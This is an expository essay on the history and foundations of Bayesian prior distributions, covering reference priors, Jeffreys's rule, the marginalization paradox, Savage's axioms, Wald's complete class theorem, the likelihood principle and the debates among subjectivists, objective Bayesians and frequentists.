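In 1979 the Spanish statistician José-Miguel Bernardo proposed choosing the prior from which the data could be expected to teach the most. Berger, Bernardo and Sun (2009), in *The formal definition of reference priors*, later made the idea rigorous. They measure what someone learns from data x by the divergence of her posterior from her prior,

∫ π(θ | x) log[π(θ | x)/π(θ)] dθ,

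where π(θ) is the prior density. Averaging this over the data that the prior predicts gives the expected information. One then imagines repeating the experiment k times and lets k grow without limit, so that θ would eventually become known exactly. *Reference priors for high energy physics* (2010) calls the limit the missing information about θ. A reference prior maximizes it.

The endless repetition is necessary because the prior that maximizes the expected information from a single toss does not represent ignorance. It gives probability one half to p = 0 and one half to p = 1, since one toss then reveals p.

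When k is large, the posterior is usually close to a normal curve with variance 1/(kI(θ)), and the expected information is approximately

½ log(k/2πe) + ∫ π(θ) log[√I(θ)/π(θ)] dθ.

The first term, in which π is the number 3.14…, is the same for every prior. The second is largest when the prior is proportional to √I(θ), so for a single parameter in a regular model, the reference prior is Jeffreys's prior. For the coin, Jeffreys's prior has only about a fifth of a bit more missing information than the uniform prior.

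When a model has several parameters, Bernardo's method works through them in order of interest. This avoids some of the faults of Jeffreys's general rule, but the prior may depend on which parameter the statistician cares about most.

### Ignorance that depends on the experiment

The Fisher information is an average over all the data an experiment might produce, so it depends on when the experimenter plans to stop. Suppose someone sees three successes in twelve trials, each with probability p of success. If she fixed the number of trials at twelve, the likelihood is 220p³(1 − p)⁹. If she planned to stop at the third success, it is 55p³(1 − p)⁹, because the last trial must be a success. The constants cancel in Bayes's theorem, so any prior chosen without regard to the plan leads to the same posterior in both cases.

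Jeffreys's prior does not. Each trial contributes 1/(p(1 − p)) to the information, and waiting for three successes takes 3/p trials on average.

| | Twelve trials fixed | Stop at third success |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher information | 12/(p(1 − p)) | 3/(p²(1 − p)) |
| Jeffreys's prior, proportional to | 1/√(p(1 − p)) | 1/(p√(1 − p)) |
| Posterior | Beta(3.5, 9.5) | Beta(3, 9.5) |
| Posterior mean | 3.5/13 = 0.269 | 3/12.5 = 0.240 |

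The means are also the probabilities of success on the next trial, so the forecast depends on what the experimenter had intended to do.

Lindley, who had attended Jeffreys's lectures in 1946, considered this an error that Jeffreys might have recognized. *Comment on "Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited"* (Lindley, 2009) points out that Jeffreys regarded a chance as real, and that ignorance of it should not depend on how someone plans to study it. Jeffreys had also condemned significance tests for taking account of results that did not occur. In their *Rejoinder* (2009), Robert and colleagues accepted the point and called it the most standard example of how Jeffreys's rule can violate the likelihood principle, which holds that data bear on a parameter only through the likelihood.

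The rule puts more weight near p = 0 when the experimenter plans to wait for three successes. A defender can't justify this by treating the plan as evidence about p, because someone who means to wait for three successes presumably doesn't expect them to be very rare, which would call for less weight near 0.

Teddy Seidenfeld argued in 1979 against objective Bayesianism, the view that people with the same evidence should have the same probabilities. He thought that rules for expressing ignorance conflict with Bayes's theorem. The cube that he used against Fisher's fiducial argument illustrates the conflict. Jeffreys's rule gives the same two priors as before, uniform in L for someone who plans to measure the edge and uniform in L³ for someone who plans to measure the volume, so the order of the measurements again affects the answer. If she plans to do both, with standard errors a and b, the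 prior is proportional to

√(1/a² + 9L⁴/b²).

She knows equally little about the cube in all three cases, yet this prior gives a third posterior from the same two measurements. She can avoid the conflict only by fixing all her research plans in advance or by keeping her first prior whatever she does next, and in either case the rule no longer determines her prior from her ignorance alone.

### A flat prior on a hundred means

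Flat priors can mislead badly when a question combines many parameters. Suppose there are 100 unknown means whose squares add up to 100, and each is measured once with a normal error of variance 1. The Fisher information doesn't depend on the means, so Jeffreys's rule gives them a flat joint prior. The posterior for each mean is a normal distribution with variance 1, centred on its measurement xᵢ.

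Measurement error adds 1 on average to each square, so the squared measurements typically add up to about 200. The posterior adds the same amount again. For the sum of the squared means it gives

mean = Σxᵢ² + 100 ≈ 300

variance = 4Σxᵢ² + 200 ≈ 1000.

The standard deviation is therefore about 32, and the true value of 100 lies more than six standard deviations below the centre. Fisher's fiducial distribution went wrong in the same way with fifty quantities.

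With a flat prior, the usual 95 per cent interval for each mean has exactly the right coverage. But anyone who adopts this prior for 100 means, even for convenience, also accepts an extreme opinion about the sum of their squares. The volume in which that sum is less than s is proportional to s⁵⁰, so the prior gives 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) times as much weight to sums below 200 as to sums below 100.

A prior that is uniform in the square root of the sum of the squared means gives a posterior for that sum centred near 100. Choosing a different prior for each question works here, but a person's opinion about the hundred means cannot depend on whether the question is about the first mean or about their squares. Actual information about the means removes the difficulty. If they come from a normal population centred on zero, its variance must be about 1, because the squared measurements average 2 and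 error accounts for 1 of that. Each mean then has a posterior centred on xᵢ/2 with variance 1/2, and the expected sum of squares is 100, with 50 from the centres and 50 from the variances.

An unbounded flat prior can fail even with one unknown. Berger and colleagues discuss an example in which θ is a positive whole number and the observation x is equally likely to be 2θ, 2θ + 1 or θ/2, rounded down (except that 1/2 is rounded up to 1). If x = 10, θ must be 5, 20 or 21. A flat prior makes these equally probable, so it gives probability 2/3 to the pair 20 and 21, and in general to the pair 2x and 2x + 1. But this pair contains θ only when x came from halving, which happens a third of the time whatever θ is. A prior proportional to 1/θ lowers the pair's probability to about 1/3.

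In particle physics, choosing a flat prior can amount to making a claim about nature. The value of the Higgs boson's mass parameter depends on the energy at which physicists define it. In a simplified version, the squared mass at low energy equals a high-energy value minus a correction that may be 10³⁰ times larger than the result. A flat prior over modest low-energy masses implies that the high-energy value and the correction agree to about thirty digits, whereas a flat prior over the high-energy values makes such agreement almost impossible and would lead physicists to expect a far heavier Higgs boson than the one they found. Physicists call this the hierarchy problem and disagree about whether the close agreement needs an explanation, a question on which neither prior is neutral.

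### The marginalization paradox

In 1973 Philip Dawid, Mervyn Stone and James Zidek described a range of cases in which improper priors lead to contradictory answers. An example that Stone and Dawid had published a year earlier concerns two quantities with exponential distributions, which could be the lifetimes X and Y of two electrical components. The second component fails at a constant rate φ and the first at the rate θφ, so θ is how many times faster the first one fails. The ratio Z = Y/X has a distribution that depends only on θ:

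f(z | θ) = θ/(θ + z)².

*The marginalization paradox and the formal Bayes' law* (2007) presents such cases as a disagreement between two Bayesians. Here, one knows both lifetimes and the other knows only their ratio. They share a proper prior π(θ). The one with the full data also needs a prior for φ and makes it flat. Integrating φ out gives her a posterior proportional to

θπ(θ) ∫₀^∞ φ² exp(−φ(θx + y)) dφ = 2θπ(θ)/(θx + y)³,

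which, once the lifetimes are known, is proportional to θπ(θ)/(θ + z)³. Her answer depends on the data only through z. Yet her colleague, who has z and knows its distribution, gets θπ(θ)/(θ + z)².

Suppose that θ is either 1 or 3, with equal prior probability, and that z is 1. She gives θ = 1 a probability of 8/11, and he gives it 4/7. No change to his prior can make them agree for every z, because their answers differ by the factor 1/(θ + z), which can't be written as a function of θ times a function of z.

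Proper priors never cause this conflict. If a posterior based on all the data depends only on z, ordinary probability theory guarantees that it equals the posterior based on z alone. *On the proper treatment of improper distributions* (2017) explains that this guarantee requires the distribution of z to satisfy a technical condition, which the flat prior violates. The flat prior gives infinite weight to every range of z, so "the posterior given z alone" has no definite meaning within her analysis. *Statistics with improper posteriors* (2018) therefore cites the example as a reason not to calculate with improper distributions as if they obeyed all the rules for proper ones.

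This removes the formal contradiction, but a person who uses the flat prior still has to remember which steps of ordinary reasoning she may no longer take. In this example the prior 1/φ makes the two answers agree, and Bernardo's step-by-step method aims to avoid such conflicts in general. The physicist Edwin Jaynes contested the paradox in 1980, and Dawid, Stone and Zidek were still answering him in 1996, according to the references in *The marginalization paradox does not imply inconsistency for improper priors*.

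### Conventions and coverage

Geisser reports that when critics denied that a prior could measure ignorance, Jeffreys answered that he claimed only a workable approximation. When Savage objected that nobody had satisfactorily defined "know nothing", Jeffreys replied, "Who needs a definition." Subjectivists accept that people will guess different priors, but Jeffreys sought a common rule because of those differences. Science is public, and an agreed prior lets readers see what the data contribute.

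Most of the examples above don't count against a default prior if it is treated as a convention, since a convention need not be anyone's opinion. But the posterior then loses some of its meaning. Suppose a coin lands heads seven times in ten tosses, and a uniform prior gives a 0.89 probability that the coin favours heads. If the prior is only a convention, that probability is only what the convention implies, and it gives nobody a reason to pay 89 cents for a bet that pays a dollar.

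Other defenders justify default priors by how often the resulting intervals contain the true value, which is called coverage. In 1963 B. L. Welch and H. W. Peers showed that, for one parameter in a regular continuous model, Jeffreys's prior brings the coverage of one-sided intervals closer to their posterior probability than other priors do. The difference shrinks like 1/n as the sample grows, instead of 1/√n. Wasserman (2006), in *Frequentist Bayes is objective*, argues that Bayesian procedures with good frequentist properties are objective for that reason. This defence could satisfy Neyman, because it treats the prior as a device for constructing intervals and evaluates them by coverage, his own standard. However, coverage has to be checked for each quantity being estimated. In the example of the hundred means, the same prior gives good coverage for each mean but not for the sum of their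 squares.

Wasserman was commenting on a debate between James Berger, who defended objective Bayesian analysis, and Michael Goldstein, who argued for subjective priors. Kadane (2006), in *Is "Objective Bayesian Analysis" objective, Bayesian, or wise?*, noted that Berger himself called subjective analysis "indispensable", so the dispute was about whether the default rules should be used as well. Another commentator, Fienberg, in *Does it make sense to be an "objective Bayesian"?*, wrote of "the fruitless search for the objective prior".

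*Bayesimax Theory* (2025) proposes a new rule, which chooses the prior by analysing a game about whether to disclose it. This rule minimizes the information from the prior and the data together, whereas Bernardo's maximizes the information the data are expected to add. Ramos, Achire Quispe and colleagues (2025) applied three rules with similar aims to one model in *Objective Bayesian inference for the Dhillon distribution*. Jeffreys's prior and the reference prior gave proper posteriors, but the "maximal data information" prior gave a posterior with infinite total weight, which cannot be used to calculate probabilities.

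Applied statisticians still use the older rules. *Bayesian inference of risk differences for multi-group bilateral data* (2026) adopts the uniform, Jeffreys and reference priors so that the data will dominate the results. There is less agreement about the theory. *Possibilistic inferential models* (2025) says Jeffreys's priors have excellent properties in large samples but finds no consensus on which default priors are right, if any. *Inferential Models* (2026) accepts that formal priors often produce excellent answers but objects to calling them objective. It recommends that anyone who wants to be Bayesian specify a "real scientific, subjective, or empirical" prior.

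Bayes had difficulty deciding what to treat as equally probable, and the same difficulty arises in choosing between models. A statistician with 20 possible explanatory variables can include or leave out each one, which makes 2²⁰ models. If she gives every model equal prior probability, she is about 96 per cent sure before seeing any data that the right model has between 6 and 14 variables. If she instead gives every number of variables equal probability, shared equally among the models of that size, the model with no variables gets 1/21 and each model with ten gets less than one part in three million. *Objective Model Prior Probabilities in Variable Selection* (2026) compares eight ways of assigning these probabilities against eight desirable properties, in search of an objective prior for general use, but does not settle on one.

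## The argument that prior beliefs must enter, from 1954

De Finetti and Jeffreys had attracted few followers by the early 1950s. The American statistician Leonard Jimmie Savage set out to put the methods of Fisher and Neyman on a firmer footing, not to join them. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), he started from axioms about choice and derived a personal probability for anything a person is uncertain about. Lindley (2000) recalls in *The Philosophy of Statistics* that Savage was surprised to find that his ideas destroyed part of the practice he had meant to justify. Stigler (2024) writes in *Bayesian issues in the 1950s* that Savage was largely alone in his views for much of the decade. In 1959 he opened a lecture in London, *Subjective Probability and Statistical Practice*, by saying he had come "to enlist your active participation in a movement".

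Savage and his allies argued that anyone who reasons consistently from data uses a prior, whether or not she admits it.

### Savage's axioms

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey notes in *Savage's Omelet* that Savage's book contains only one worked example of a decision. Someone has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. She can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. Suppose she values an omelet at one unit per egg and counts washing a saucer as a loss of 0.2 units. If the egg is good with probability p, the three acts are worth 6p, 4.8 + p and 5 on average, respectively. She should use the bowl if p is above 0.96, throw the egg away if p is below 0.2, and otherwise use the saucer.

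Savage worked in the other direction, from choices to probabilities. He assumed neither probabilities nor values, only that a person's preferences among acts obey certain axioms:

- She can rank any two acts, and her rankings are consistent: if she prefers f to g and g to h, she prefers f to h.
- If two acts have the same result whenever some event happens, her preference between them does not depend on what that result is. Savage called this the sure-thing principle.
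- How she ranks two results does not depend on which event has happened.
- If she would rather stake a prize on A than on B, she would do so whatever the prize.
- She prefers some result to some other.
- If she prefers one act to another, she can divide the world into events so improbable that changing either act's result on any one of them would not reverse her preference.

(A seventh axiom deals with acts that have infinitely many possible results.) On Savage's definition, she thinks A more probable than B if she would rather stake a prize on A. Suppose C cannot happen together with A or with B. A prize on "A or C" and a prize on "B or C" both pay if C happens, so by the sure-thing principle C cannot affect her choice between them. She must then think "A or C" more probable than "B or C" exactly when she thinks A more probable than B, as she would if her probabilities added up. The sixth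 axiom lets her measure probability by dividing the world into many almost equally probable events, such as the possible results of a long series of fair coin tosses, and counting how many of them together are about as probable as A. Savage proved that exactly one probability distribution fits her preferences, and that she chooses as if maximizing an average value, which he called expected utility.

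The sure-thing principle is the axiom that people most often break. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg, an American economist, described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first choice implies that red is more probable than black, and the second implies the reverse. Savage's defenders answer that the axioms describe how people ought to choose, not how they do. But people who choose this way have a reason, which is that they know the chance of red but not the chance of black. A coin drawn from a tray of known composition differs from a coin of unknown origin in the same way. Anyone who doubts priors that lack evidence is therefore likely to doubt the sure-thing principle too.

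The statistician Peter Walley dropped the requirement that a person can always rank two acts, and gave each event a lower and an upper probability instead of a single probability. Lindley called this an unnecessary complication and said he had yet to meet a case where it succeeded and a single probability failed.

The egg also differs from a parameter because breaking it shows whether it was good. Savage's theory gives probabilities to events on which the results of acts depend, and nobody can make a prize depend on whether a coin's θ exceeds one half. The axioms therefore give firmer support to probabilities for observables than to priors on parameters.

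### Wald's theorem on admissible rules

Abraham Wald arrived at priors while developing Neyman's idea of judging methods by their results. He assigned a loss to each possible error and defined a decision rule's risk at each parameter value as its average loss over repeated samples. A rule is admissible if no other rule has a risk at least as low for every parameter value and lower for some. Wald proved in his complete class theorem that, under certain conditions, every admissible rule is either a Bayes rule, which minimizes the average risk under some prior, or a limit of such rules.

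The proof is short when the parameter has only two possible values. Plot each rule as a point whose coordinates are its risks R₁ and R₂ under the two values. By choosing between two rules at random, a statistician can reach any point on the line between them, so the points form a region without dents. An admissible rule lies on the lower left edge of this region. Through its point runs a straight line with the whole region on or above it, and the rule therefore minimizes

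aR₁ + bR₂

for some a and b that are not negative. After rescaling so that a + b = 1, this is the average risk for someone whose prior probabilities for the two values are a and b.

The theorem counts against some standard habits. Suppose a quantity is either zero or a known positive amount, and an experimenter tosses a fair coin to decide which of two instruments will measure it. The two possible values are one standard error apart with the weak instrument and four with the strong one. She might test at the 5 per cent level whichever instrument she gets, or she might reject zero whenever the data are at least 2.37 times as probable under the positive value.

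| | 5 per cent test each time | One likelihood cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| False rejections, weak instrument | 5.0% | 8.7% |
| False rejections, strong instrument | 5.0% | 1.3% |
| False rejections overall | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Missed effects, weak instrument | 74.1% | 64.1% |
| Missed effects, strong instrument | 0.9% | 3.7% |
| Missed effects overall | 37.5% | 33.9% |

The fixed cutoff is better by Neyman's own standard, since it misses fewer effects with the same rate of false rejections. A Bayesian would also use it if she put prior odds of 2.37 to 1 on the effect being zero and considered both errors equally serious. But she would use the same cutoff with even prior odds if she considered a false rejection 2.37 times as bad as a missed effect. Lindley acknowledges that a coherent person's actions reveal only the product of her probabilities and her values. So although an admissible rule behaves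 as if it came from a prior, that prior need not be anyone's belief.

Admissibility is also a weak recommendation. A rule that always estimates θ as 0.7, whatever the data, is admissible because no other rule does as well when θ is 0.7. It is the Bayes rule for someone certain of that value. The forum essay *Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian* (2025) uses such rules against the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who holds that any method of reasoning is good only to the extent that it approximates an ideal Bayesian. The essay treats Wald's theorem as the best argument for the Bayesian side, but points out that the proof never uses the idea that a prior summarizes what someone knows. A frequentist can choose a prior just because the resulting rule has low risk.

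In *The 1988 Wald Memorial Lectures* (1990), Lindley said that Wald had left out coherence, and that adding it leads to the Bayesian view. Wald's theorem alone lets a person use a different prior for each problem, whereas coherence would require her to keep the same one.

### The likelihood principle

Jeffreys's rule gave different answers for three successes in twelve trials, depending on whether the experimenter had fixed the number of trials or planned to stop at the third success. Significance tests also depend on this plan. If p is one half, the probability of three or fewer successes in twelve trials is 0.073, while the probability of needing twelve or more trials to reach the third success is 0.033. By the usual 5 per cent standard, the result is significant only if the experimenter planned to stop at the third success.

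The likelihood principle rules this out, since it treats results with proportional likelihoods as the same evidence about the parameter. In 1962 the American statistician Allan Birnbaum derived it from two premises that many frequentists accepted, without using a prior:

- **Conditionality.** If someone chooses between two experiments by a random draw that has nothing to do with the parameter, the evidence is the same as if she had simply performed the chosen one.
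- **Sufficiency.** If two results of an experiment differ only in a detail whose probability does not depend on the parameter, they carry the same evidence.

We can apply them here by supposing that a fair coin decides between the two plans, and that either way the result is three successes in twelve trials. The probability of getting this result through the first plan is ½ × 220p³(1 − p)⁹, and through the second it is ½ × 55p³(1 − p)⁹. Given that one of these happened, the probability that it was the first is 220/275, or 0.8, whatever p is. Sufficiency therefore allows us to ignore which plan the coin chose. By conditionality, each result in the combined experiment carries the same evidence as it would without the coin, so the two original results carry the same evidence.

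James Durbin objected in 1970 that applying sufficiency first discards the record of which plan the coin chose, so conditionality can no longer be applied. The philosopher Deborah Mayo argued in 2014 that the proof uses two incompatible standards for one result. It applies sufficiency to probabilities for the combined experiment, while conditionality requires probabilities for a single plan, so a frequentist who accepts conditionality has no reason to accept the sufficiency step. Michael Evans showed in 2013 that the premises lead to the full principle only if we also assume that when one result carries the same evidence as a second, and the second carries the same evidence as a third, the first carries the same evidence as the third. Mayo's objection bears on this assumption, because she argues that the standard changes from one comparison to the next.

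Bradley Efron, the American statistician who invented the bootstrap, called the likelihood principle "rigorously verifiable and yet wrong" in his reply to Lindley. His example concerned 23 surgical patients who had stayed in hospital for 1 to 29 days. A researcher had calculated an average stay of 5.35 days, leaving out the most extreme tenth at each end, and wanted to know how accurate it was. Efron drew 2,000 new samples at random from the 23 numbers, recalculated the average each time, and obtained a 90 per cent interval of 4.42 to 7.25 days. This method violates the likelihood principle because it depends on samples that nobody observed. Lindley answered that Efron had no model, and therefore no likelihood to which the principle could apply, and that his method would have treated the numbers the same way if they had come from geophysics.

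Edwards, Lindman and Savage (1963), in *Bayesian Statistical Inference for Psychological Research*, concluded from the principle that it is entirely proper to collect data until one has proved a point or run out of "time, money, or patience". Yet someone who tests a true hypothesis at the 5 per cent level after every observation, and stops at the first significant result, will reject it about 37 per cent of the time within a hundred observations, and is certain to reject it eventually if she never gives up. With a flat prior and normal measurements, her 95 per cent posterior interval will exclude the true value whenever she stops at a significant result.

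A Bayesian who gives the hypothesis some probability of its own, and spreads the rest over the alternative with a proper prior, is much harder to mislead. Some sequences of data will at some point become 20 times as probable under her alternative as under the hypothesis. Their total probability is at most 1 under the alternative, so it is at most 1/20 under the hypothesis, however long she continues collecting data. The stopping problem is therefore a far stronger objection to the automatic use of flat priors than to the likelihood principle.

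A person can accept the principle without using a prior. George Barnard, an early champion of it, compared hypotheses by their likelihood ratios alone and suggested demanding a ratio of 100 for important choices and 20 for lesser ones. Avoiding a prior is harder when there is a second unknown. The likelihood of a mean, for example, depends on the spread, so someone who does not know the spread must remove it somehow. Lindley counted at least a dozen proposals for doing so without a prior. A Bayesian averages over the spread, which is simple but requires a distribution for it. Barnard replied that simply adding up the likelihood over the second unknown was a reasonable approximation when the data were informative about it, which in effect meant using a flat prior where it made little difference.

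### Two measurements and the distance between them

To illustrate the danger of averaging over unobserved data, subjectivists often use the earlier example of two measurements, each equally likely to fall anywhere within 1/2 of θ. Let d be the distance between the measurements. For a given d, their midpoint is equally likely to lie anywhere within (1 − d)/2 of θ, and the interval between them contains θ if the midpoint lies within d/2 of it. The probability that it does is

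d/(1 − d) if d is at most 1/2, and 1 if d is larger.

This is about 1 in 100 when d is 0.01. Averaging over d, whose density is 2(1 − d), gives the overall coverage of 50 per cent. Distances below 1/2 contribute 1/4 and distances above 1/2 contribute the other 1/4.

Suppose someone offers even odds on every such interval because her rule has 50 per cent coverage. An opponent can bet that the interval contains θ when d is above 1/3, and bet against it when d is below 1/3. He wins 7 out of 8 bets of the first kind and 4 out of 5 of the second, without knowing anything about θ. A Bayesian with a flat prior avoids these losses. For her, θ is equally likely to lie anywhere within 1/2 of both measurements, a range of width 1 − d, so her probability for the interval is d/(1 − d) when d is at most 1/2 and 1 when d is larger. Subjectivists take this to show that a conclusion should depend on the data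 in hand, and that Bayes's theorem ensures this automatically.

A follower of Fisher can agree that 50 per cent is the wrong figure to report and still find the right one without a prior. The distribution of d does not depend on θ, so d shows how informative the measurements are but not where θ lies. Fisher called such a statistic ancillary and recommended calculating probabilities only among samples with the same d, which again gives d/(1 − d). The example therefore does not show that a prior is necessary.

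B. L. Welch pointed out in 1939 that conditioning can make tests less powerful on average, a drawback for anyone who follows Neyman. The Indian statistician Debabrata Basu later showed that some problems have several ancillary statistics, that conditioning on different ones can give different answers, and that it may be impossible to condition on all of them together. Conditioning also doesn't use outside information. If θ is the length of a plank that a sawmill sold as eight feet, a prior can include that fact, which d does not contain.

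Savage joked that fiducial inference tries to make the Bayesian omelet without breaking the Bayesian eggs, meaning that it seeks a probability for the parameter given the data without using a prior. In the case of the two measurements, Fisher seems to succeed, but only because his answer coincides with the one from a flat prior. Savage did not dismiss Fisher's aim, however. In *On Rereading R. A. Fisher*, Savage (1976) thought that Bayes's essay had stimulated Fisher more than it had many who call themselves Bayesians.

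### Lindley's five steps

Lindley put the case for priors on parameters most directly, in five steps:

1. Statistics is the study of uncertainty.
2. Uncertainty should be measured by probability.
3. Uncertainty about data, given the parameters, is measured this way.
4. Uncertainty about parameters should be too.
5. Inference then consists of applying the rules of probability.

For the second step, Lindley measured uncertainty by comparing it with draws from an urn. If a person is as uncertain about an event as about drawing a red ball from an urn in which 30 of the 100 balls are red, her uncertainty is 0.30. Proportions in an urn add and multiply as probabilities do, so her uncertainties should too. Lindley also cited the arguments of de Finetti and Savage, including the sure-loss argument. Hardly anyone disputes the third step, and he thought the fourth met the most resistance. He answered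 the complaint that Bayesians assume parameters are random by saying that they assume only the axioms and deduce the rest.

Lindley used the urn to extend probability to parameters without asking anyone to bet on them. He assumed that a person can compare two uncertainties directly, apart from any reward. De Finetti would have asked what makes such a comparison right or wrong when the event is "θ exceeds one half". Lindley partly agreed, writing that the best check on a distribution for a parameter is to score the predictions it leads to.

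Peter Armitage rejected the argument at its second step. He gave the example of Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill, who began their 1950 study of lung cancer suspecting air pollution more than smoking. Armitage thought that entering this suspicion into their calculations would have served no purpose. They had real uncertainties, such as whether their comparison group was biased, but dealt with each by argument and further inquiry.

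Barnard objected to the rule that the probabilities of a hypothesis and its negation add to 1. A hypothesis such as "θ is one half" gives the data a probability, but "θ is not one half, or the whole model is wrong" does not. Lindley answered that all probabilities are conditional on a list of hypotheses, and that a person can add to the list when she thinks of another. This answer keeps the rules intact but makes every posterior probability depend on which hypotheses someone has thought of.

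David Cox complained that a probability of one half based on flimsy information counts the same as one based on a massive database. The philosopher Karl Popper had made a similar charge in 1958. He said that a subjectivist gives heads probability one half before tossing a penny, and still does after a million tosses with equal numbers of heads and tails, as if the evidence were irrelevant. According to Stigler, Savage replied by letter that someone who knows the million results gives two heads in a row probability 1/4, but someone new to the coin should give it more, such as 1/3 with a uniform prior. The more evidence someone has, the less further tosses would change their opinion. Popper wrote back that he could not read Savage's book for at least five months, and he reprinted his paradox essentially unchanged.

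Cox's more serious worry was that other people had no reason to care about his opinion unless he based it on explicit evidence. He was helping to write a report on whether mobile telephones endanger health, and could say roughly what his own probability was that they do, but he wanted to know what it ought to be. Lindley replied that the relevant probabilities are the client's, not the statistician's. But the readers of a public report are not the client either, and Lindley admitted that his theory did not cover several people with conflicting aims.

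### When the data outweigh the prior

Scientists who start from different priors need some reason to expect agreement. Edwards and colleagues offered the principle of stable estimation, which gives the conditions under which a person may replace her prior with a uniform one. The likelihood must be concentrated in a narrow range, and her prior density must be nearly constant within that range and not enormously higher anywhere else. If the density varies by a factor of at most 1 + β inside the range, and the contribution from outside is negligible, the posterior probability of any part of the range lies between 1/(1 + β) and 1 + β times its value under a uniform prior.

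Suppose a coin lands heads 7,000 times in 10,000 tosses. Nearly all the likelihood lies between θ = 0.68 and θ = 0.72. The Beta(3,3) prior, which favours balanced coins, varies by a factor of 1.165 over that range and is not much higher anywhere else. A posterior probability that would be 0.05 with a uniform prior must then lie between 0.043 and 0.058.

The principle fails if someone's prior is very low for the values that the data support. In a message he recorded for a colleague in 1957, Savage said he was so sure extrasensory perception does not exist that only tremendous amounts of data would change his mind. The principle fails more often when a hypothesis specifies a single value. Suppose a coin lands heads 5,100 times in 10,000 tosses, and someone initially gives probability one half to its being exactly fair. If she spreads the other half evenly over all values of θ, the coin's probability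 of heads, her probability that it is fair rises to 0.92, although a significance test rejects fairness at the 5 per cent level. If she spreads it only between 0.48 and 0.52, her probability that the coin is fair falls to 0.31, so her conclusion still depends heavily on her prior after 10,000 tosses. Armitage used this dependence to defend significance tests, arguing that scientists usually choose large samples when they expect small effects, and that the prior for the alternative should reflect that.

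Convergence can also fail if the unknown is an entire curve. *Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian* cites examples by David Freedman and Persi Diaconis in which a Bayesian never reaches the truth, no matter how much data she collects. Anthony O'Hagan, another Bayesian, said that scientists need not reach consensus if even the likelihood is subjective, as Lindley held. Lindley replied that two people with different likelihoods will still settle on the right one of two hypotheses if the data favour it, on average, under both likelihoods.

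Fisher had used the convergence argument against priors in 1934. If the form of the prior makes no difference, he wrote, we may ask what it "is doing in our reasoning at all". The statistician Norm Matloff posed a similar dilemma to the biostatistician Frank Harrell and others on the social network X, in an exchange he collected as *Debate between N. Matloff and F. Harrell on Bayesian vs. frequentist Analysis* (2025). He argued that if different priors give the same result, the analysis is essentially frequentist, and if they give different results, nobody can say which is correct. Another participant replied that a range of expert opinions is useful in itself. Savage answered Fisher that how quickly the data outweigh a prior depends on the prior. That is a good reason to report results under several priors when the data are few, but it gives a reader no basis for deciding which of them to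 believe.

### Coherent but wrong

John Nelder told Lindley that a person can be coherent and wrong. Lindley answered that a coherent person is never wrong on the evidence she has, and that anyone can be wrong with hindsight. His answer defends her honesty, but it doesn't show that her conclusions are useful to others. Suppose she is so sure a coin is nearly fair that her prior for θ, the chance of heads, is Beta(50,50), and that θ is actually 0.8. After ten tosses, her 90 per cent interval will always miss 0.8, because even ten heads would raise its upper limit only to about 0.62. She is still coherent, and she expects her intervals to contain the true value 90 per cent of the time. They would do so exactly, on average, across coins that varied as her prior describes.

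*Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian* complains mainly about such cases. Its author would rather have a reasoner who approaches the truth as data accumulate and whose stated probabilities match how often things happen, and says that coherence guarantees neither. One commenter thought it pointless to choose between coherence and calibration when everyone wants both. The author answered that a person who picks her prior to get good coverage is no longer using it to express what she knows. The same commenter challenged frequentists to give a probability for a coin known only to be biased. The author replied that an estimate of one half minimizes the largest possible squared error, which gives the same number as indifference without treating it as a belief.

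In *Comments on Wasserman's "what is Bayesian/frequentist inference?"*, Deborah Mayo treats low long-run error rates as a by-product of a further frequentist aim, finding out how well the data at hand have tested a claim. If a procedure had little chance of revealing a flaw, finding none is poor evidence that there is none. A coin that does not favour heads would give fewer than seven heads in ten tosses at least 83 per cent of the time. By her standard, then, if a coin gives seven heads, the claim that it favours heads has passed a moderately severe test. Unlike the posterior probability of 0.89, the 83 per cent figure does not depend on anyone's opinion about θ.

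In the comments on another post, *Query*, Mayo argued that even a perfectly reliable machine for reading a person's degrees of belief would not give science what it needs, since scientists want to know about the world and not about each other. The statistician Christian Hennig agreed that a "true" belief is as much an idealization as a "true" frequency distribution, but thought eliciting beliefs could help with decisions.

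Error rates do not depend on anyone's beliefs about θ, but they hold only if the model is right. Lindley observed that newer estimates of the gravitational constant usually fall outside the confidence limits of older ones. The limits reflected the scatter among measurements but not any bias the measurements shared, because repeating them in the same laboratory does not reveal it. A Bayesian would include a distribution for the bias. No frequency data support that distribution, but leaving it out means assuming the bias is zero.

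### Models and priors as assumptions

Frequentists assume a model, so a Bayesian can ask why they object to assuming a prior as well. Cox's answer was that a model is meant to capture something about the world and that others can test it, at least in part. He saw no comparable reason to take an interest in someone else's prior. Gelman, himself a Bayesian, imagined a blunter critic, who says that if he really believed your prior, he could save himself the effort of analysis by showing you the data and asking for your posterior.

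Matloff accepts a prior based on previous data and calls the resulting analysis frequentist. He also accepts that people act on hunches in private life, but would keep hunches out of medical research because "one cannot check feelings". Harrell replies that verifying even an assumption such as normality takes a surprisingly large sample, and that the objectivity of frequentist methods is an illusion. In *Against overly restrictive definitions*, Gelman likewise denies that his priors are any more subjective than the normal distributions and regressions in frequentist textbooks.

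They are right that people choose both the model and the prior, but data from one coin can test the model better than the prior. Ten thousand tosses can show whether heads come in runs, which would count against the model of independent tosses. The tosses also reveal a great deal about the coin's θ, but that is only one value, which can hardly show whether the prior had the right shape. A statistician with a thousand coins from the same mint could check the prior almost as well as the model, but she cannot do this for a parameter that occurs only once, such as a physical constant.

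Matloff's distrust of models also led him to reject the likelihood principle. Since all models are wrong, he saw no reason to rest everything on a likelihood calculated from one. Efron had given more practical reasons for resisting Bayesian methods in *Why Isn't Everyone a Bayesian?* (1986), mainly examples of data analysis that were fairly easy by Fisher's or Neyman's methods and difficult by Bayesian ones. Computers have since removed much of that difficulty. By 2000, according to Philip Dawid, Bayesians could analyse realistic models too complex for most classical statisticians.

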